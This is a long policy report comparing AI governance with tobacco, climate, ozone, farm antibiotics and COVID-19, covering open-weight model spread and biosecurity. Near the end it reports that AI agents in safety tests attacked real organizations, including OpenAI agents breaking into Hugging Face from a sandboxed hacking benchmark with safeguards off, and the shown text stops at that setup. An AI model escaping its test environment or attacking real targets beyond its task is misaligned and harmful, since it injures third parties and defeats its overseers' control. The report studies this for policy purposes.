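The low rate of exploitation for software flaws does not carry over to engineered pathogens. The rate is low because attackers can choose the easiest of tens of thousands of flaws and ignore the rest. A single successful release of an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people, even if no other design were ever used. The open-weight lag may not carry over to biology either, and AISI says its results apply only to hacking.

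Defence is also harder in biology. A company can send a software fix to every customer at almost no cost, while a vaccine needs trials, production and people willing to take it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. They also note that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of the language model GPT-3. A small developer could therefore build a dangerous biological tool before any frontier developer had seen the capability, and defenders might have no time to prepare.

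Defenders have one advantage in biology, because an attacker needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer, and software has no comparable checkpoint. This makes avoidance more valuable against pathogens than against hackers. Equipment in hospitals and power stations falls somewhere in between, because a software fix can be available long before the operator can shut the machine down to install it.

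### Whether to slow the spread

The dispute over open-weight models became urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that on 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence.

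Their best evidence came from the breach itself, which Hugging Face said it could detect only with a Chinese open-weight model because a closed model had refused to help. Developers train closed models to refuse many security questions, which also obstructs defenders. The Trump administration had reportedly considered banning the leading Chinese models, but by September, according to Mozilla, Washington had decided against a ban.

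Those who favour limits reply that nobody can recall a released model and that users can strip out its safeguards. One critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei said he would not support a ban. He wants the government to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

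Testing looks like the better policy because it would apply only to models with dangerous abilities, but a US testing requirement would not bind developers in China. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that even nuclear controls required an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

A developer can also limit a model before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement in the score. Anyone who downloads the model could also try to train it on the missing material. The step is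 worth copying because it does little harm to honest users, but it delays the spread of hacking ability only slightly.

The US government has instead tried to limit who can train the next models. Chinese developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November 2026, chips in such data centres have needed a US licence if the centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, twice the present gap, if it loses this access completely.

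In Toner's terms, the rule targets the frontier, where controls are most likely to work. It does not affect models that people have already downloaded. It could lengthen the buffer for later models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Raschka's figures suggest the gain would be limited. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the best open model would be Amazon's Ergo, and the lag at release would grow from about two months to about six. Those four months would help most if someone also paid for more people to check and repair software, since a shortage of such people delays fixes now.

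## Lessons from tobacco and climate change

A few months' warning helps only if governments act on it, and they have often taken decades to respond to slow harms. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in 1950, but the first global tobacco treaty came into force 55 years later. Scientists made a sound estimate of global warming in 1979, but emissions were far higher by the time countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer, agreeing to limit the chemicals that destroy it within about 13 years of the first warning.

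### Tobacco from 1950 to 2005

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. More convincing evidence came in 1950 from case-control studies, which compare patients who have a disease with similar people who do not. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. The odds of being a smoker were 14 times higher among the cancer patients. People could still easily doubt the danger from everyday experience, because most smokers never got lung cancer and those who did usually got it decades after they started smoking.

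In January 1954 five American manufacturers responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that appeared in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million people. The companies said they believed their products were safe and promised to support impartial research. But a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, one of the five, had reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link with cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one believed smoking causes lung cancer.

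In 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report on the dangers of smoking. Congress then required a mild warning on cigarette packets and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Tobacco companies continued until 1999 to say that nobody had proved smoking harmful. A year earlier, they had settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005.

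The tobacco industry's campaign delayed the response to smoking but did not stop it. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports that the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, an average relative decline of about 2.5% a year. The rate had fallen to about 24% by 1998, so more than half of the decline came before that year's tobacco settlement.

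### How funded doubt worked

The companies paid for their promised research through a committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Much of the money went to research that had little to do with how smoking affects health. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the council funded said their work was related to that question at all. The companies could still advertise their support for science and tell smokers that research would settle whether cigarettes were harmful.

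Tobacco companies could mislead policymakers without faking results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a group of scientists, a group of policymakers and a propagandist who passes on only the results that suit an industry. For example, suppose scientists run 100 small, honest studies of a harmful product, and 30 of them, by chance, find no link with disease. A policymaker who reads ten studies at random will see about seven that find a link and three that don't. If a company then sends over all 30 studies that found no link, the policymaker will have seen seven studies that find a link and 30 that don't.

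This method is cheap, because other people have already paid for the studies, and it works best when studies are small enough for chance results to be common. Journalists can unintentionally add to the harm, since in the model, reporting that gives both sides a "fair" hearing slows policymakers' progress towards the truth. The model shows only that the method can work, and the evidence that companies used it comes from historians.

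Tobacco companies also used voluntary promises to delay regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. Companies promoted them anyway to avoid mandatory rules and gain access to ministers. Children in Britain still saw plenty of tobacco marketing after one such agreement. This is a good reason to be wary of AI developers' safety frameworks (published policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds) unless outsiders can check whether the developers follow them.

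Internal documents did the most to discredit the tobacco industry. A first batch leaked in 1994, and the 1998 settlement made millions more public. The settlement also closed three industry research bodies, and a 2006 court ruling barred American companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. But the documents came out more than 40 years after the Frank Statement. Lawsuits uncover only what people wrote down, and *INDRA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for searching industry archives, notes that tobacco lawyers organized seminars on "caution in writing". A regulator who wants to know what a company has learned about its product should ask early, before the company has reason to fear a lawsuit.

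### Which measures cut smoking

The evidence is best for higher prices, according to *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a review of 84 studies that rated the evidence on how each measure affects the share of people who smoke. In the table, the price estimate is typical of studies in high-income countries, and the figures for workplaces and restaurants are assumptions in *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*. The last two rows use *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021), which compared 175 countries and scored each policy from 2 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). Each extra point was associated with 2.1% fewer smokers for health warnings and 1.8% fewer for advertising bans. The table multiplies these figures by three, the difference between the weakest and strongest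 scores.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Strength of evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| A price rise of 10% | 4% fewer cigarettes smoked | High |
| A ban on smoking in all indoor workplaces | 6% fewer smokers | Moderate |
| A ban on smoking in all restaurants | 2% fewer smokers | Moderate |
| Strongest instead of weakest health warnings | About 6% fewer smokers | Limited |
| Strongest instead of weakest advertising ban | About 5% fewer smokers | Limited |

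Raising tobacco taxes also increases government revenue. If tax makes up half the price of a packet, doubling it raises the price by 50%. At the rate in the table, sales would fall by 20%, but the government would collect 60% more because it would earn twice as much on each packet sold. Young people respond to price two to three times as strongly as older people, so higher prices are especially good at preventing addiction.

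Smoke-free laws also protect people who don't smoke. A review by Akter, Islam and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes*, found that these laws were associated with about 10% lower odds of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

No single measure in the table would have cut the American smoking rate from 42% to 9%. Governments added measures over decades, and smoking became less socially acceptable during that time. Flor and colleagues estimate that if 155 countries had adopted the strictest laws and high prices in 2009, the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers by 2017, a reduction of 11%.

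The treaty's own effect is less clear. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) found no sign, in data from 71 countries, that the treaty had sped up the global decline in cigarette consumption. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, across 170 countries excluding China, there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 ten years after ratification than if earlier trends had continued, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million.

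The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Paraje and colleagues also found that youth smoking rates fell much faster in the 23 countries that raised tobacco taxes substantially around the time they ratified. A treaty probably helps most where governments use it as an occasion to pass effective laws. But according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), only 41 countries tax tobacco at the recommended level, and tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year.

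Success can also weaken the institutions that produced it. Stobbe reports that the Trump administration eliminated the federal Office on Smoking and Health and its advertising campaign. Federal surveys still collect data on smoking, but the government has stopped analysing them and advising policymakers, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. University researchers calculated the 2024 smoking rate instead. An AI monitoring office that prevented disasters could also be eliminated, because its successes would be hard to see.

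### Climate change from 1979 to 2015

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The estimate has held up well. The report's foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late, because the oceans would delay the warming.

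Two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science. Countries agreed on a climate convention in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every country promised to set its own target and submit a new one every five years. By then, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

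Oil companies had good information throughout this period. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected every known temperature projection that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed. The 16 projections, from 12 documents, averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent scientists.

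Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched later temperatures within the margin of error. Some were high and low versions of a single forecast; counting each forecast once, 10 of 12 (83%) matched. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72%. The predictions NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

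In public, the company said something different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses tobacco and energy as precedents for AI. It argues that independent risk assessment could have protected consumers and rewarded energy companies that innovated responsibly. The climate case only modestly supports this argument. Five of the 12 documents in the Exxon study were published scientific papers, and academics and government scientists had reached similar results. Governments had the projections they needed but were reluctant to pay the cost of acting on them.

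Independent assessment could do more for AI than for climate change, because universities can build climate models but cannot afford to train a frontier AI system. METR could detect Anthropic's acceleration only because the company gave it access to internal data.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends using simulations so that policymakers need not wait for harm. Climate simulations rest on well-understood physics, and scientists have tested them against decades of measured temperatures. Forecasts of AI progress have no comparable track record, and the speedup in 2026 surprised even the AI Futures Project. AI simulations are useful for exploring possible outcomes, but they cannot yet justify a policy as strongly as climate models can.

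### What the IPCC's consensus procedure achieved

Scientists volunteer to review published work for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on the scientists' drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any country can object to a sentence, but the scientists can reject wording that the evidence does not support.

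This gives governments a common set of facts. Oil exporters take part in the approval, so they cannot easily dismiss the findings when negotiations begin. The conclusions became firmer as evidence accumulated, from a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 to an "unequivocal" one in 2021.

Agreement on the facts did not settle who should cut emissions or by how much, and the panel's mandate bars it from recommending policies. The panel's procedure can also favour caution. The sea-level projections in its 2007 report left out possible acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not yet estimate it reliably. A full round of reports takes about six years. At the rate METR has measured since 2024, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete would double at least 18 times in that period, so a scientific panel on AI would need to report far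 more often.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

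Climate negotiators produced a treaty as quickly as ozone negotiators did, with the 1992 convention coming 13 years after the Charney report. But unlike the climate convention, the ozone treaty contained binding limits from the start, and countries soon made them much stricter.

A few companies made most CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if science showed they were dangerous, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop. A Philip Morris executive had made a similar promise in 1954, saying the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful. But cigarettes were most of Philip Morris's business, and it had no safe product to sell in their place.

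Substitutes made the limits on CFCs affordable. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants quickly, while safer refrigerants took longer to develop. DuPont expected to sell these replacements, so regulation would close one of its markets but create another.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits would only have halved CFC production by the end of the 1990s, too little to let the ozone layer recover. But the treaty required experts to reassess the evidence at least every four years, and it let members tighten existing limits by vote without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Poorer countries received money and extra time to comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, which removed much of the benefit of refusing to join.

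### Which of these mechanisms apply to AI

Four features help explain why governments were slow to control smoking and carbon emissions.

| Feature | Smoking | Carbon emissions | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed harm | Decades | Decades to centuries | Years to decades | Partly |
| Diffuse victims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Concentrated producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the frontier |
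| Growing sunk investment | Yes | Yes, very large | Small | Yes, but much of it is reusable |

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the tobacco and oil industries' demands for more proof. It places a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 article against climate action. The three are hard to tell apart when their subjects are blacked out. The similarity is weak evidence of bad faith, since an honest sceptic would also ask for evidence.

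The better argument is that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth mission, after nine successes that helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. Similarly, an AI catastrophe might come without a long run of smaller disasters for officials to count.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from AGI, because there are no past cases to calibrate an estimate. Tobacco was different, because researchers in 1965 could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. This difference weakens the case for drastic measures based on the analogy alone. But Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that produce evidence, and propose 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks. Someone who doubts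 the danger can support most such rules, and Kapoor and Narayanan already accept auditing and transparency.

A slow loss of human influence would be spread over nearly everyone, so no single person would have much reason to campaign against it. Other harms fall on people who can organize, such as the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. These groups are likely to win protections for themselves first, but those protections may do little for people without a union.

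An industry with few producers can coordinate a campaign to cast doubt on evidence of harm, as the five tobacco companies behind the Frank Statement did, but it is also easier to regulate, as CFC makers were. Few companies produce frontier AI models, though many others can use and modify the models released with open weights.

Casper and colleagues worry about the industry's influence on research. They cite Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), who compared large technology companies with tobacco companies and found that most of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues also object that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies. A general note that some authors had other affiliations was later added to the article. Such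 ties are a reason to require disclosure, but they do not show that the article's argument is wrong.

AI company leaders have also behaved very differently from tobacco executives. Amodei and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have publicly warned about their industry's product, while tobacco scientists' warnings stayed inside their companies for decades. But companies whose leaders warn the public can still be guarded about details, as Anthropic was in its August statement about its own acceleration.

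**Growing sunk investment.** A coal plant can run for 40 years, so each one a company builds gives it another reason to oppose limits on carbon. AI companies are also spending heavily on chips and data centres, but chips become outdated within years, and a data centre can run a well-tested model as easily as a dangerous one. Safety tests or slower development would therefore leave most of the equipment useful. The companies still have a reason to resist, because these measures would hurt investors who paid for rapid growth.

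Users' dependence on AI may be hard to undo. Once a hospital or government office has replaced the staff who knew how to do the work without AI, it cannot quickly go back. Each such change makes AI harder to restrict later, just as each new coal plant makes emissions harder to cut. Governments should therefore decide which services must be able to run without AI while those staff are still there.

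## Lessons from antimicrobial resistance and COVID-19

Antibiotics become less effective as people use them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in 1945, but there are still no binding global limits on antibiotic use, although a few countries have greatly reduced it on farms. COVID-19 spread much faster than antibiotic resistance. Most governments took strong measures within about two months, which was still too slow.

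### How shared drugs lose their power

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply. Each course therefore helps the patient but makes the drug slightly less effective for everyone else. Economists call this a commons problem, in which people overuse a shared resource because each user gets the benefit and suffers only a tiny part of the harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course of antibiotics for a mild illness is worth £10 to the patient and lowers the drug's future value by a millionth of a pound for each of 50 million people. The total loss is £50, but the patient's share is only a millionth of a pound, so the patient takes the drug. For a serious infection, the course might be worth thousands of pounds. A good policy therefore has to cut low-value uses without blocking valuable ones. Gradual disempowerment has a similar structure, because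 a firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings while everyone shares the loss of human influence.

In his Nobel lecture, Fleming imagined a man who treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin, breeds resistant bacteria and passes them to his wife, who dies. Farmers soon created the same problem by adding small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1969 a British committee led by the biologist Michael Swann concluded that this endangered human health and recommended keeping medically important antibiotics out of feed unless a vet prescribed them.

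Britain restricted penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters in 1971, but farmers could switch to other antibiotics. One of these, avoparcin, turned out to promote resistance to vancomycin, an important hospital antibiotic. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 and all antibiotic growth promoters in 2000, six years before the European Union's full ban took effect, according to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*. An AI law that listed particular techniques could similarly let developers switch to unlisted ones.

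### The toll so far and the forecast to 2050

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, counts deaths in two ways. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. Deaths associated with resistance are those that would not have happened if the patients had never had the resistant infections.

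| | 2021 | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable deaths | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| Associated deaths | 4.7 million | 8.22 million |

A 2014 review projected that antimicrobial resistance would cause 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Scientists criticized that estimate, but it helped persuade governments to take resistance seriously.

The *Lancet* study also estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which cause many dangerous hospital infections, could prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance. The first figure includes deaths from non-resistant infections, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that governments should not neglect ordinary care while they wait for a technical breakthrough.

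About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant in 2023, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that in Europe, infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, against a target of a 5% fall. Resistant *E. coli* infections rose by more than 16%, against a target of a 10% fall. The article also reports that bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter* have almost halved since their pandemic peak in 2021.

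### How Dutch and Danish farms cut their use

Antibiotic use on Dutch farms doubled between 1999 and 2007. In 2005 researchers discovered that MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, was common in Dutch pigs and spreading to farmers, their families and vets. The government formed a task force but set no strict targets, according to *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use*. The government went further only after the discovery that much of the chicken in Dutch shops carried resistant bacteria.

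The government then told the industry to cut its use from the 2009 level by 20% in 2011, 50% in 2013 and 70% in 2015. These targets had no scientific basis and mainly reflected public pressure, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion on measures to reduce the need to use antimicrobial agents*. But they gave farmers a clear goal. Use fell 56%, from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 217 tonnes in 2013, as *A summary index for antimicrobial resistance in food animals in the Netherlands* reports. Progress then slowed, and the industry reached the 70% target several years late.

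Benchmarking put pressure on individual farms. Dutch farms must register the antibiotics they use, and SDa, the country's veterinary medicines authority, calculates how many standard daily doses the average animal on each farm receives a year. Farmers can see how they compare with an action threshold, and a farm that exceeds it two years in a row counts as a persistent high user. SDa also benchmarks the vets who prescribe the drugs. National sales in 2025 were 77.2% below the 2009 level, according to SDa's *Het gebruik van antibiotica bij landbouwhuisdieren in 2025* (2026).

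Denmark relied more on penalties. *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage* (Lopes Antunes and Jensen, 2020) examines its Yellow Card scheme for pig farms, which began in 2010 with limits of about twice the average use. A farmer who exceeds the limit has nine months to get back under it. A farmer who misses that deadline must agree a plan with a second vet and accept quarterly inspections, all at the farmer's expense. By 2018 the government had lowered the limits four times. For young pigs, the limit fell from 28 to 20.2 doses a day per 100 animals.

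By January 2011, use was falling in 82% of the young-pig herds that had previously used the most. The government did not issue its first cards until August 2011, so farmers seem to have responded to the warning letters it sent in mid-2010 and to the prospect of a penalty. Part of the fall may be chance, because herds selected for unusually high use in one period tend to move towards the average in the next. The study also had no comparison group of farms outside the scheme. The Dutch evidence lacks a comparison group too, but use there had doubled before the programme began, so a fall of three quarters would have been unlikely without the programme.

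Using fewer antibiotics often reduces resistance, but not always. By 2005, ten years after Denmark banned avoparcin, fewer than 3% of the *Enterococcus faecium* bacteria from Danish broiler chickens resisted vancomycin, according to the *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*. But when the United States withdrew the antibiotic enrofloxacin from poultry in 2005, resistance in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, barely changed in the following years (*Interventions to reduce antimicrobial use in livestock*).

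Regulators also have to keep their thresholds strict. Antibiotic use in Dutch broiler chickens rose by 24.7% in 2025, and the industry does not yet know why. More than half of the farms with conventional, fast-growing breeds exceeded SDa's action threshold, and almost a third were persistent high users. Under a looser transitional threshold that the industry agreed with the agriculture ministry, only 27% exceeded the threshold and 7% were persistent high users. A transitional threshold can be reasonable, but its figures alone make the problem look much smaller.

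An AI regulator could copy the registration of use, the public targets and the falling limits, but for AI, fixed standards are safer than limits based on an industry average. One Danish pig farm has almost no effect on the average of thousands, but if a handful of frontier developers all weakened their safeguards, the average would fall too and none would look unusual.

### Paying for drugs that doctors should rarely use

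Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve for infections that nothing else can cure, but a company that sells few doses cannot recover the cost of developing it.

Britain responded by paying for antibiotics by subscription. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying up to £10 million a year each for two of them, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. The contracts can last ten years, so each drug could earn up to £100 million. The companies have no reason to push sales, and the health service can be confident of having the drugs when it needs them.

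The scheme fixes the incentive, but one country's payments are too small to revive the industry. Bringing a new antibiotic to market can cost billions of dollars, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*. WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) still describes the supply of new drugs as stagnant. Several large countries would need to pay in proportion to their size. Governments could use the same kind of contract for AI defences that must be ready even when they are not in use, such as teams on standby to repair critical software.

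### Global plans without enforcement

WHO's member countries adopted their first global action plan on antimicrobial resistance at the World Health Assembly in 2015. By 2026, 173 countries had national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries reported that their plan was both funded and fully implemented. Only 36% had a national reference laboratory that could test selected bacteria and fungi for resistance, against a 2030 target of 80%. Countries assess themselves for these figures, so the true position could be worse.

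In May 2026, the assembly approved a second plan, which aims to cut deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. Health Policy Watch reports that this plan is not legally binding either. WHO's director-general will report on progress in 2027, 2029 and 2031, but a country that does nothing faces no penalty.

The Dutch and Danish programmes also started with monitoring, but they required farms with bad figures to change something. Enforcement does not explain all of the difference in results, since Denmark and the Netherlands are rich countries with good laboratories and veterinary services. WHO could not get the same results merely by adding fines. Still, an international AI agreement that only collected reports would probably resemble the global plans, with many signatories and little change in what developers do.

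### COVID-19 as a test of slow takeoff

A slow AI takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna tested these three advantages against the pandemic. She argued that it offered all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

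Governments had experience with SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. But the measures that had worked against SARS were not enough for COVID-19, because people without symptoms could pass it on. Krakovna expects a similar difficulty with AI if advanced systems differ from earlier ones in ways that make the old safeguards ineffective.

Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month to prepare while COVID-19 was spreading in China. Most did not use that time to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, though both were cheap compared with the likely damage.

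Agreement also came late. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as overblown or no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

Some readers objected to the comparison. One thought the pandemic was closer to a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, while people in a slow takeoff would see AI's effects around them for years, as they see cars. Krakovna partly agreed, suggesting that the response during 2020 is most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 to one lasting years. She said she was not very confident in the analogy. But she doubted that seeing AI in daily life would settle the argument about its risks, since people with harmless household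 robots might take them as proof that the risks were exaggerated.

Another reader pointed out that most institutions acted between mid-January and mid-March 2020. A two-month delay was disastrous against a virus but would matter little in a takeoff that gave people years to decide. Developers can also study failures in weak systems and prevent them in strong ones, whereas governments cannot stop every new disease from emerging. This reply has become less reassuring since November 2026, when several forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI research to 2027. The same reader also acknowledged that a slow takeoff may never produce the kind of crisis that made governments act in March 2020.

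The best evidence against Krakovna's pessimism is that experience with earlier outbreaks helped. Taiwan created a permanent command centre for epidemics after SARS hit it hard, and had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person in 2020 than most of Europe. According to a later comment on Krakovna's essay, governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Faster action was not always better, since Canada and Britain banned travel from affected countries when Omicron was already spreading at home. Institutions therefore seem to apply past lessons best when a new threat closely resembles the last one.

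Countries have been slower to prepare for the next pandemic. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but in May 2026 they still could not ratify it because they had not settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits.

### Five cases compared

The table compares these two cases with tobacco, climate change and ozone. It shows the number of years until binding rules took effect, which happened after countries agreed on them.

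| Case | Early warning | Binding action | Delay | Who profited from delay | Can the harm be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950, cancer studies | 2005, WHO treaty | 55 years | Tobacco companies | Partly, since risks fall after people quit |
| Climate | 1979, Charney report | 2005, Kyoto Protocol | 26 years | Fossil fuel companies and users | Very little for centuries |
| Ozone | 1974, CFC research | 1989, Montreal Protocol | 15 years | CFC makers, modestly | Largely, over decades |
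| Farm antibiotics | 1969, Swann report | 2006, EU ban on growth promoters | 37 years | Drug makers, farmers and vets who sold drugs | Sometimes |
| COVID-19 | January 2020, outbreak in China | March 2020, national lockdowns | 2 months | Almost nobody for long | Spread yes, deaths no |

The delays depend heavily on the dates chosen. The delay for antibiotics would be 61 years if counted from Fleming's lecture, or two years if counted only up to Britain's first restrictions. The delay for COVID-19 was 17 years if SARS counts as the warning.

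Governments moved fastest where people were visibly dying within weeks and no industry gained much from delay. Among the slower cases, they moved fastest on ozone, where companies had substitutes to sell. Visible harm and profits may both have affected how fast governments moved, but five cases are too few to separate their effects.

### How far history can guide AI policy

Writers on AI risk often choose these cases because governments failed in them, so the table cannot show how often governments fail. A fair sample would also include false alarms and dangers averted in time. Before 2000, for example, programmers repaired software that could not handle the new century's dates. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Such successes are easy to leave out because there is no disaster to study.

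The difference in speed is harder to correct for. In the nine months that a Danish farmer has to reduce antibiotic use, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete would increase about five- to eightfold if recent growth continued. A deadline that worked well for pig farms could therefore allow an AI developer to stay in breach until its systems were far more capable than those the regulator had examined.

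If fast change made the harm obvious, it could also shorten the delay, as it did with COVID-19. AI may help officials analyse evidence and draft rules faster. A government cannot count on either, but it can adapt the Danish scheme without them. A developer that crossed a safety limit would have to stop the activity at once, and would use the grace period to fix the problem before it could resume.

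## What AI incidents have taught and how they are reported

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked real people or organizations during safety tests. Google confirmed a similar case in September. A gradual takeoff is supposed to let people learn from early failures, and these incidents are a good test of whether they do, because the known damage was small. Most of what outsiders know comes from reports that these organizations chose to publish.

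### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an AI agent to use a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and most were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products to see the models' full abilities.

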